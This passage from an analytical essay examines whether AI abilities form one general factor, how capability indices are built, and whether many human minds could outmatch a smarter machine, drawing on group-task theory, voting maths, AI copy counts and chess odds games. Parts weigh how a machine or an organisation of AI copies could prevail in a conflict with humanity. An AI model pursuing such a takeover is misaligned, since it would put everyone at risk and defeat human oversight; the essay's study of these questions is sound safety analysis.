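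Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, used far more varied material, analyzing 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One factor explained almost 70 percent of the variance, but two other factors were larger than chance would produce.

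*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. The snapshot contains scores on all 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first component accounted for 79 percent of the variance.

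| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Share of variance, first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | almost 70% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies used different methods, so small differences between the percentages mean little. But the table is strong evidence that the abilities of current AI models do not vary independently.

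The correlations extend across subjects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks, and compared how they rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. So a model's rank on a mathematics benchmark predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

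### What the general factor leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed a wider collection of benchmarks and found that the first component captured only about half the variance. A second component was on the edge of statistical significance. Models scored high on it if, relative to their general level, they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

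The article gives two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

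The earlier argument for rapid growth would be stronger if the general factor were deep than if it were contingent. If it is contingent, each ability needs its own data and training, though a company with enough money could still improve all of them.

In another test of whether one number is enough, Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the others. Several factors together predicted the hidden scores slightly better than a single factor did, but this advantage disappeared when he switched to a different family of prediction methods.

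A general factor also separates strong models from weak ones better than it identifies the best. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks and found a strong general factor, along with smaller factors specific to each benchmark. When they adjusted for influences such as who submitted a model and how that person had tuned it, the overall order stayed largely the same, with a correlation of 0.86 between the old and new rankings. However, only one of the models in the original top 1 percent remained in the top 1 percent.

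### Why the factor may be inflated

A general factor explains a larger share of the variance in test scores among AI models than among people, but that does not show that machine intelligence is more unified. If children aged five to fifteen were tested on reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball, the older children would do better at all three. A strong general factor would therefore appear even if the three skills were unrelated among children of the same age.

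Release date is the AI counterpart of age. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the release dates of 757 models and the rank of their estimated capability. To see how much of the general factor comes from this trend, Krakauer predicted the scores of 19 models from their release dates and analysed only the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu made a similar adjustment to 96 configurations, which reduced the general factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks by 14.9 points, from 74.5 percent. Much of the factor remained in both studies.

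Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in a large collection of open models appears to be a stand-in for their size. Hardy and colleagues also found that their general factor rose steadily with size. The factor might then reflect the fact that bigger models do better, which developers already knew.

AI models learn from much of the same internet text. A model trained on more of it, or on a cleaner version, may score higher on many benchmarks at once even if no single ability explains the improvement.

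The general factor also depends on which benchmarks are used. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and companies train their models to do well on the popular ones. A skill that every model lacks completely cannot weaken the factor, because if they all score zero there is no variation to analyse. So the factor can be strong even when all the models share large gaps. In a comparison of only ten models, Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on a visual pattern test often used to measure human intelligence had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of standard benchmarks.

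How much this inflation matters depends on the question. To find out whether AI models have a single capacity like Spearman's *g*, researchers should remove the effects of date and size. But they should keep those effects when asking whether future machines could surpass people at nearly everything, since a steady rise in many abilities at once would produce such machines. Zhu makes the related point that the trend over time contains real progress.

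### Whether reasoning models weakened the factor

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI has already peaked. He grouped models by release period and analysed each group's scores on four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent among seven from the following six months, and 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He attributes the decline to companies beginning to specialise after they had all taken the same approach of building larger models on more data.

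The last group contains only four models, which is far too few to support the conclusion. As a check, Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks, and the first component's share still reached 64 percent about one time in twenty. With four models it would do so more often. He could not run the check on the last group, and he describes that group's result as provisional. When he added those four models to all the earlier ones, the share stayed above 90 percent.

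He has somewhat better evidence from five benchmarks, on which the share fell from 92 to 77 percent between the two middle periods. But each of those periods has only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the drop. In Zhu's snapshot from July 2026, long after reasoning models had become common, the first component still explains 79 percent of the variance. The snapshot uses different benchmarks, so it can't show whether the factor has weakened since 2023, but the factor clearly still exists.

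Krakauer also reports that once he subtracts the general factor, most benchmarks correlate negatively with one another, which he takes as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself causes most of this pattern. Each model's remaining scores must roughly cancel out, so a model that does better than expected on one benchmark must do worse than expected on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. How the benchmarks group together is more informative. School arithmetic still correlated positively with programming, and competition mathematics with graduate-level science, which suggests at least two narrower abilities beneath the general one.

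### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch turns the general factor into a published number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a *capability*, and each benchmark a *difficulty* and a *slope*, and connects them with a formula:

score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. With a slope of 1 it gives:

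| Capability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Suppose model A scores 88 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and model B scores 27 percent. The curve puts A two units above the benchmark's difficulty and B one unit below it, so A is three units more capable than B. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a small gain in capability produces a larger change in score, so the same two scores would put the models 1.5 units apart.

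Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, A and C can be compared through B. Such links are useful because developers stop reporting old benchmarks once models get nearly everything right.

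The index's units and zero point are arbitrary, as Epoch AI explains. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the index. The current scores therefore don't show that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch claims that the steps on its index are equal, at least in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. The index would then be an interval scale like Celsius, though not a ratio scale like length.

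### Where the units come from

A 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, disputes even that the steps are equal. It argues that the data consist only of scores, and that someone has to choose a curve to convert differences in score into differences in capability. The logistic curve is the usual choice, but other curves fit about as well. When the index's developers tested a straight line with a floor and a ceiling, it explained 87 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 86 percent for the logistic curve.

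The choice affects how large an improvement appears to be. If one model goes from 50 to 60 percent on a benchmark and another from 88 to 98 percent, the two have improved equally on a straight line. On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, the first has gained 0.4 units and the second 1.9, nearly five times as much. We can't tell from the scores which is right. The three units between 88 and 27 percent also depend on the curve as well as on the two models.

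According to the essay, a different curve would still give the same order of models and roughly the same spacing. Its larger objection is to the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, just shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

The essay applies this to the index's apparent acceleration in 2024. Reasoning models arrived around then, but so did many new mathematics and coding benchmarks, whose slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. Part of the acceleration might therefore come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. The essay calls its evidence for this far from conclusive.

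Even if everyone agreed on the curve, the index would still measure how likely a model is to answer benchmark questions correctly, and capability is broader than that. Chess players, for example, can be rated so that doubling a player's strength always doubles the odds of winning, which gives a true ratio scale. But the best chess programs never lose to people, so on that scale they could come out as thousands or millions of times stronger. According to the essay, we probably wouldn't want to call them millions of times better at chess, since much of their advantage comes from never making a serious mistake.

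Measuring capability in hours does not solve the problem either, although time has a true zero. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. But when Epoch's index was launched, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to a gain of only about 5 points on it. The same progress therefore looks explosive when measured in hours and steady on Epoch's index, and no experiment has shown which is correct.

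The essay's argument against multiples is persuasive. The index can support the claim that one model is more capable than another across a range of benchmarks, but not that it is ten times smarter. The differences can still be large. By the essay's own account, we can often tell which of two gaps is larger without a unit. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is bigger than the one between Iceland and the United States.

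### People and models on four axes

Researchers have found a general factor in people and, separately, in models, but these findings don't guarantee that both can be ranked on the same scale. Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract visual puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single capability score can account for both results, because the group with the higher score would have to do better on both kinds of test.

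In 2026, researchers extended Epoch's index to deal with this. They included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models, and described each test-taker by four abilities instead of one. The formula weights the four abilities differently for each benchmark, adds them up, compares the total with the benchmark's difficulty and converts the result into a score with the same S-shaped curve. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most. The results are as of the end of August 2026.

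| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, advanced mathematics | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Freelance projects, long software tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on the newest models |

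These results depend heavily on assumptions. The researchers had scores for only about 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and at first, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. They got stable axes by requiring experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and by assuming that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, with the best models still below average adults in fluid intelligence but close to passing every group in agentic capabilities.

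AI models' lead over people on science tests does not by itself prove that they are better at research. Generalists scored 22 percent on one four-option test, slightly worse than guessing, and people with doctorates in chemistry scored only 43 percent on a chemistry test. Such tests reward a memory that covers an entire field, which few people have and which AI models get from their training.

Still, four axes give a more useful answer than one. At the end of August, no model led human experts on every axis that allows a comparison, because the experts were ahead on abstract puzzles. If recent trends continue, the researchers expect models to pass committees of experts in agentic capabilities by mid-2027 and the top human performers in fluid intelligence by mid-2028, though their ranges extend years in either direction. Models would then lead on all three comparable axes.

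That would not mean dominance over every task, because each axis combines many tasks and can hide a weakness in any of them. Haznitrama and colleagues found such a weakness in models playing a game of searching boxes for hidden tokens. Their eleven human volunteers mainly had trouble remembering where they had looked, and did almost perfectly once they could see a record of their moves. The models had that record from the start, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest version that used pictures.

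## Whether many minds add up to a greater one

The second premise of the adding argument is that people's intelligence adds up, as lengths do and temperatures don't. Whether it does depends on the kind of work.

### Three kinds of group task

The psychologist Ivan Steiner, in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), sorted group tasks by how the members' efforts combine:

- In an *additive* task, the group's result is the sum of what its members do. Picking apples is additive.
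- In a *disjunctive* task, one success is enough, so the best member decides the result. A group solving a riddle needs only one person to see the answer, provided the others recognise it as right.
- In a *conjunctive* task, everybody has to succeed, so the weakest member decides the result. Climbers on one rope move at the pace of the slowest.

Groups usually fall short even of these limits, because members coordinate badly or make less effort than they would alone. The French engineer Max Ringelmann reported in 1913 that eight men pulling on a rope together produced only about half the total force of their separate pulls.

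In a conjunctive task, which succeeds only if every member does their part, adding people makes failure more likely. Suppose 1,000 people know a password and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of selling it. The chance that at least one of them sells it is about 63 percent. If only ten people know it, the chance is about 1 percent.

A conflict with a machine would involve all of these kinds of task. Building drones is largely additive, so humanity's numbers would help a great deal. They would help much less with spotting a flaw in the machine's plan, which is disjunctive. Keeping every sample of a dangerous virus locked up is conjunctive, and having more people would make that harder.

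### A majority vote

Voting can make a group more reliable than any of its members, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each of them independently has a 55 percent chance of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

P = Σ (k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k) ≈ 0.84

Here k is the number of people who vote correctly, and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose those k people from the 101. On average 55.55 people vote correctly, with a standard deviation of 5, so the group is wrong only when the number of correct votes is at least one standard deviation below average. A group of 1,001 such voters is right 99.9 percent of the time.

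The formula works just as strongly in reverse. If each person has a 45 percent chance of being right, the majority of 101 people is right only about 16 percent of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure further.

The benefit of adding voters depends on their making mistakes independently. Suppose that on four questions out of five each voter has a 60 percent chance of being right, but on the fifth a popular misconception cuts the chance to 35 percent. Each voter is right 55 percent of the time overall. In a large crowd, the majority gets nearly all of the ordinary questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 80 percent of the time, whether the crowd has a few thousand voters or eight billion.

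### The best of eight billion

If one person can solve a problem alone, success depends on how good the best person is. Suppose ability at some task follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. We should expect the best of 8 million people to be about 5.3 standard deviations above average, and the best of 8 billion to be about 6.4 above. On a scale with 15 points to a standard deviation, such as IQ, having a thousand times as many people raises the expected best score by only about 17 points. Another thousandfold increase, to 8 trillion people, would add roughly one more standard deviation.

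The gains are small because people far from the average are rare. We would need about 10^23 people, far more than any realistic population, to expect one of them to match a machine 10 standard deviations above the human average.

Nobody knows whether real abilities follow a bell curve that far out, so the exact figures mean little. But if they do, the ability of a population's best member rises only slowly as the population grows. Humanity would also have to find its most able person, who may never have gone to school.

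### Steps that must follow one another

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much time a team can save when some steps have to wait for others. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply it to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file editor. With s workers, the work goes faster by a factor of:

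S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

The letter p is the share of the work that people can do at the same time. If a project would take one person 100 days, and several people could split 90 days of that work but the other 10 days consist of steps in a fixed order, p is 0.9.

| Workers | Days needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.09 | 9.9 |
| 8 billion | just over 10 | just under 10 |

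One worker who was ten times as fast would finish the project in 10 days, slightly sooner than all of humanity working together. Faster thinking shortens the steps that a crowd can't divide up, though not those that depend on waiting for a physical process, such as growing cells or curing concrete.

Amdahl's law also leaves out the time people spend coordinating. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) compares it with Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late project makes it later because everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 1,000 people form 499,500. The same paper describes Gustafson's law as a counterpoint. A larger workforce may not finish one project much sooner, but it can take on more projects in the same time. Human minds come closest to adding up to a greater one when they work in parallel like this. People run millions of farms, laboratories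 and factories at once, which no individual could do, however clever.

Grace's example of a weapon that takes a hundred thousand people a few years to build belongs at this end of the range. If they are all doing useful work, one person would need hundreds of thousands of years, so nearly all of the work must be divisible. Grace is therefore right that one machine somewhat smarter than a person could not come close to building the weapon alone. The machine would have to be enormously faster than a person, find a much quicker method, or work as a great many copies.

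### One champion against a crowd

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. Four young players served as official advisers and published recommended moves before each vote. Kasparov won in 62 moves over four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat a crowd of nearly 70,000 in 2024. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, played more than 143,000 people in a version of chess with shuffled starting positions. The crowd forced a draw by repeatedly checking his king.

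Chess ability does not simply add up across players, or 50,000 opponents would have easily beaten Kasparov. But the crowds played far better than their average member, and most members playing alone would have lost quickly to any of these champions. Choosing a move is mainly a disjunctive task, in which one member's good idea is enough if the others recognise it, so a crowd can play about as well as its strongest members.

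Voting rules make it harder for a crowd to play chess well. If 60 percent of voters want to attack but split evenly between two ways of doing it, a timid move with 40 percent support wins. Voters can also start one plan and switch to another a few moves later. Advisers reduce both problems by giving everyone the same plan to support, but the game then measures the advisers' skill at least as much as the crowd's. In Kasparov's 1999 game against the World, voters usually followed Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser who worked closely with a group of volunteer analysts. When one of her recommendations late in the game didn't reach them in time, they chose a weaker move. Kasparov also had the advantage of being able to read the crowd's discussions on a public forum.

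Three games are too few to show that larger crowds do better. The champions, the starting positions and the help available all differed, strong players often draw anyway, and some voters may have consulted chess programs. Chess also allows only one move at a time, which removes a crowd's greatest advantage. In a war, 50,000 people can do 50,000 different things at once. The games are good evidence against premise 2 as a general rule, but we can learn little from them about conflicts in which both sides can act in many places.

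### A general factor for groups

Groups might have something like the general factor that psychologists find in individuals, with some groups better than others at almost everything. Anita Woolley and colleagues tested this in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. One factor accounted for more than 40 percent of the variance in the groups' scores. It also predicted how well the groups later did on a more complex task, such as playing draughts against a computer.

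Surprisingly, the factor was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence. Its correlation was 0.15 with the group's average intelligence and 0.19 with that of its most intelligent member. It was more closely related to how well members read emotions from photographs of eyes and to whether they took roughly equal turns in conversation.

Later studies disagree about whether groups have a general intelligence factor. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several samples in 2017. They found little support for a single factor and showed that a few people making hardly any effort could produce the appearance of one. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three new studies in which individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies and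 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how a group worked together predicted its performance better than its members' individual skill did.

Researchers still dispute how much members' own intelligence contributes to a group's, but neither side's results support treating a group's intelligence as the sum of its members'. Like *g*, a group factor only compares those who took the tests, so it cannot show that a group of five is more intelligent than one person. Nobody has measured it in a group of a million.

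### Corporations and markets

Some writers say that corporations and markets are already superintelligences. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that when people fear a machine that pursues one goal and ignores everything else, they are describing capitalism. The novelist Charles Stross calls corporations "slow AI".

There is a good case for the comparison. Boeing can design an airliner that no engineer could design alone. A corporation can outlive its founders, and it can pursue profit in ways that few of its employees would choose. Scott Alexander accepts this much in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, his reply to Chiang. He observes that everyone who works at Facebook knows that people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He calls both corporations and future AI systems "non-human optimizers".

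Alexander objects that a resemblance cannot show that the danger from AI is unreal. Fusion power stations would resemble stars, but the existence of stars is no reason to think we will never build the stations. Some of his readers answered that Chiang was warning about capitalism, not assessing AI. If so, Chiang's warning and the warning about AI could both be right.

In a 2015 essay, Alexander argued that corporations are not superintelligent, because organising minds does not raise them to a new level. His examples were that no number of chimpanzees could learn to write by forming a team, and no number of eight-year-olds could beat a chess grandmaster. These examples fit disjunctive tasks, in which a group does only as well as its best member. They don't cover work like Boeing's, which people can divide into thousands of parts and which a large organisation does better than any individual.

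Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction. In an Arbital entry comparing corporations with superintelligences, he grants that corporations are superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel. At other work, he thinks, they perform at about the level of a very good individual. In 2010, for example, even a company as large as Microsoft would probably have lost if its best Go player had faced the world champion. Corporations are also not efficient in Arbital's sense, which means making no errors that an observer could predict. Share prices come closer, because traders who spot an error can profit by correcting it, but a market only produces prices and cannot draw up a plan and carry it out.

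Bostrom's definition excludes existing firms in any case, because a collective superintelligence has to far outperform every cognitive system that exists today. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) go further in *From AGI to ASI* and use organised groups as the standard. They expect a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually any task, in at most a tenth of the time, when the experts have ten years and the technology of 2010. The comparison is with the experts' best possible result, whether it comes from their most able member or from a team of the ideal size. Like Arbital's efficiency, this standard doesn't require adding up human intelligence.

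The corporate analogy is more useful as a warning about goals and power than as evidence about ability. A company that could never beat Kasparov at chess can still close the factory that employs half a town. Humanity's survival alongside corporations is not much reassurance about AI either. Corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order, go on strike or talk to a journalist, while an organisation of AI copies might have no members who could do so.

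### How many copies there could be

Premise 3 of the adding argument assumes that the machine is alone. But Karnofsky estimated in Cold Takes in 2022 that the computing power used to train a system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He assumed that training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy, and that the first system able to do anything a person working remotely could do arrives around 2036. A later date would make the number of copies larger.

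Suppose training a model takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so a copy uses 3.2 × 10^21 operations in a year, and the computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for that long. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computation, the number would fall to 3 million. Reasoning models have made that higher requirement a serious possibility, because they do much more computation for each answer than earlier models did.

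Karnofsky points out that his figure is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. He also expects copies to work on using computing power more efficiently, so the same hardware could run even more of them. The danger he describes depends on the copies coordinating, which systems with rival owners might not do.

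*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a leading company running 200,000 copies of an AI programmer. The copies are judged equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. In the scenario, this workforce makes the company's progress on algorithms only four times faster, because research is limited by more than programming.

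Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computing power available for the same money grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on it by a factor of 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by a factor of 3. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. Ten years of such growth would give a factor of 10 billion, so for every copy of an AI system a company can run today, it could then run more copies than there are people.

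But that would require annual spending on hardware to grow almost ten-thousandfold in a decade. Genewein and colleagues therefore also leave out spending growth, and estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of 4 a year. After ten years, the same money would still pay for about a million times as much work. They warn that more advanced systems may each need much more computing power, and that companies may use much of the supply for research instead of running copies.

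None of these figures is a reliable forecast. However, the adding argument doesn't show that people will always greatly outnumber machines, so that assumption has to be justified separately.

### Why copies coordinate well and err together

A company that hires a thousand people has to train them, and each has to learn what the others know. Copies of an AI system would avoid most of this work, according to *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), because they can start with the same knowledge and briefing, and can exchange computer code and complete records of their experiments. They also presumably won't leave to start a competing company. Genewein and colleagues add that developers can duplicate a system's memory along with its program, so a copy that has spent a month learning a job could become a thousand experienced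 workers. Developers can also pause copies and restart them when needed.

This sharing has limits. A reader commenting on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* notes that if developers train a million copies on different tasks, they probably can't merge them into one model of the original size that does every task equally well. The copies would remain specialists that have to consult one another.

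Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. If 101 copies have the same blind spot on a question, their majority vote is no more reliable than a single copy. When copies barely differ, the best is hardly better than the average, although repeated attempts by the same model can still vary. An opponent's trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. Trammell thinks this similarity is a severe limitation today but expects it to fade, because developers could train copies to think more differently from one another than people do.

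Even diverse copies would have to do some work in sequence. Trammell gives the example of trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulation of the factory, would let them do more of this work at once. But at any given moment, a project can use only so many researchers. Trammell expects a large one-time increase in that limit when copies replace people, and considers it an open question how fast the limit would rise afterwards.

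### What teams of agents have done

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that human-level AI may arrive as societies of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) responds that groups can become stupider as well as cleverer. Experiments with current agents support both views.

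Mieczkowski and colleagues had teams of one to five copies of the same model work on programming projects with twenty parts each. When they assigned the parts in advance, teams finished faster on projects with mostly independent parts and gained almost nothing on projects with mostly sequential ones, as Amdahl's law predicts. The median speed was 1.36 times that of a lone agent. When the agents had to divide the work themselves, the median fell to 0.88 times, slower than one agent working alone. Agents overwrote one another's files, started parts that depended on others not yet written, and spent whole rounds exchanging messages. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

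Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar weakness. Agents work together efficiently when one uses another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer, but they have trouble working as long-term colleagues when nobody is in charge.

On other problems, communication helps a great deal. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents share their findings through a common folder while they worked on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. A communicating team solved as many problems as a group four times its size whose agents worked separately, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. In another test, four agents had to write the smallest possible program to recognise handwritten digits with high accuracy. Together they got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461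 for the best human entry and 3,160 for the best agent working alone. But separate agents sometimes did better when computing power was short or when they couldn't clearly tell whether they were making progress.

Mathematics provides the largest examples. In September 2026 dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. They wrote it in the programming language Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared map of which statements depended on which, so that any agent could see what was ready to work on. A researcher occasionally told them what to prioritize.

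Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, without that platform or a researcher directing them. One agent led the other 999, and they tracked tasks in an ordinary database. They finished about nine times as fast as the original run, but the speedup doesn't measure the benefit of extra agents, because the newer team used a different model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof.

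In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days. More than 100 authors wrote the human proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages, according to Scientific American. The agents had a much easier starting point than those authors, who had to discover the proof. The same is true of Fermat's Last Theorem, where the agents followed a known route. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads the human effort to formalise that proof, told The Next Web that the result shows what formalisation can now do but nothing new about mathematics.

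These projects show that dozens or even a thousand copies can stay coordinated on one enormous task, but the work suited copies unusually well. A long proof breaks into thousands of smaller ones, and each needs only one successful attempt. Lean also rejects invalid steps, so the agents' shared mistakes could waste time but not spoil the result. Few plans in business or war can be checked this way.

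It is unclear whether more copies of a model can solve harder problems or only finish sooner. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that they mainly add speed, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows. He expects that even billions of copies of today's models would struggle to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he says there is still little data. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, challenges the strongest version of his view, because many people credit a large swarm of agents with it. Nobody can tell how much the swarm contributed beyond the model itself without a run of the same model using far fewer agents.

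## How far skill can make up for fewer resources

Hoel argues that humanity would beat even a machine a hundred times smarter than a person. His first example, in The Intrinsic Perspective, is a chess game against such a machine when it has only its king and pawns. Hoel is not a practised player, but he expects to win easily by trading piece for piece until the machine has almost nothing left. He calls this a no-win scenario because the machine's skill at finding good moves is useless when no sequence of moves would save it.

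Hoel thinks that intelligence often matters less as games get more complex, because the future becomes harder to predict and numbers, position and resources count for more. He suggests that in StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time, a 30-second head start would probably let great human players consistently beat a superintelligence. The machine might think a hundred times faster, but its side of the game would still run at the same speed. In another game he describes, Conquer the World, a lone agent has to defeat every nation on Earth. This is like a game of StarCraft in which the machine starts with one drone and humanity's bases already cover the map.

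Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has argued the opposite. He compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster, and saw no point in discussing the details of the fight because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

Each argument holds for some chess positions. A grandmaster beats every amateur when starting with a full set of pieces, but loses to almost anyone when starting with only a king and pawns. The open question is how large a disadvantage a given amount of skill can overcome. Chess lets us measure this because strong players have long given weaker ones *odds*, removing some of their own pieces before the game.

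### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested Miles's claim by playing against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The chess rating formula predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 76 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Masters are rated about 2200, and titotal estimated their own rating at 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. With equal pieces, the formula predicts that titotal would score the equivalent of about one win in 1.3 million games.

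| Missing from Stockfish's side | Results for titotal |
|---|---|
| Queen | Lost 1 game out of 10 |
| Two bishops | Won 2, lost 2 |
| Rook | About 20 games before the first draw, then 30 more before the first win |
| Knight | Lost every game |

In the points that beginners learn, a rook is worth 5 and a bishop 3, so a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but it helped titotal far less. A rook starts in a corner behind other pieces and usually becomes useful late in the game. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and had usually lost most of the advantage by the time the rook could move freely. Similarly, an army that needs months to mobilise can lose most of its advantage before it is ready to fight.

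Extra pieces are also worth more to better players. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, the title below grandmaster. The figure is about 600 points for a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Weak players soon lose the extra piece through a mistake, which is why titotal's father could often win without his queen when titotal was a child. Stockfish could not do this against titotal as an adult. By the same reasoning, humanity's larger resources would protect it only to the extent that people used them competently.

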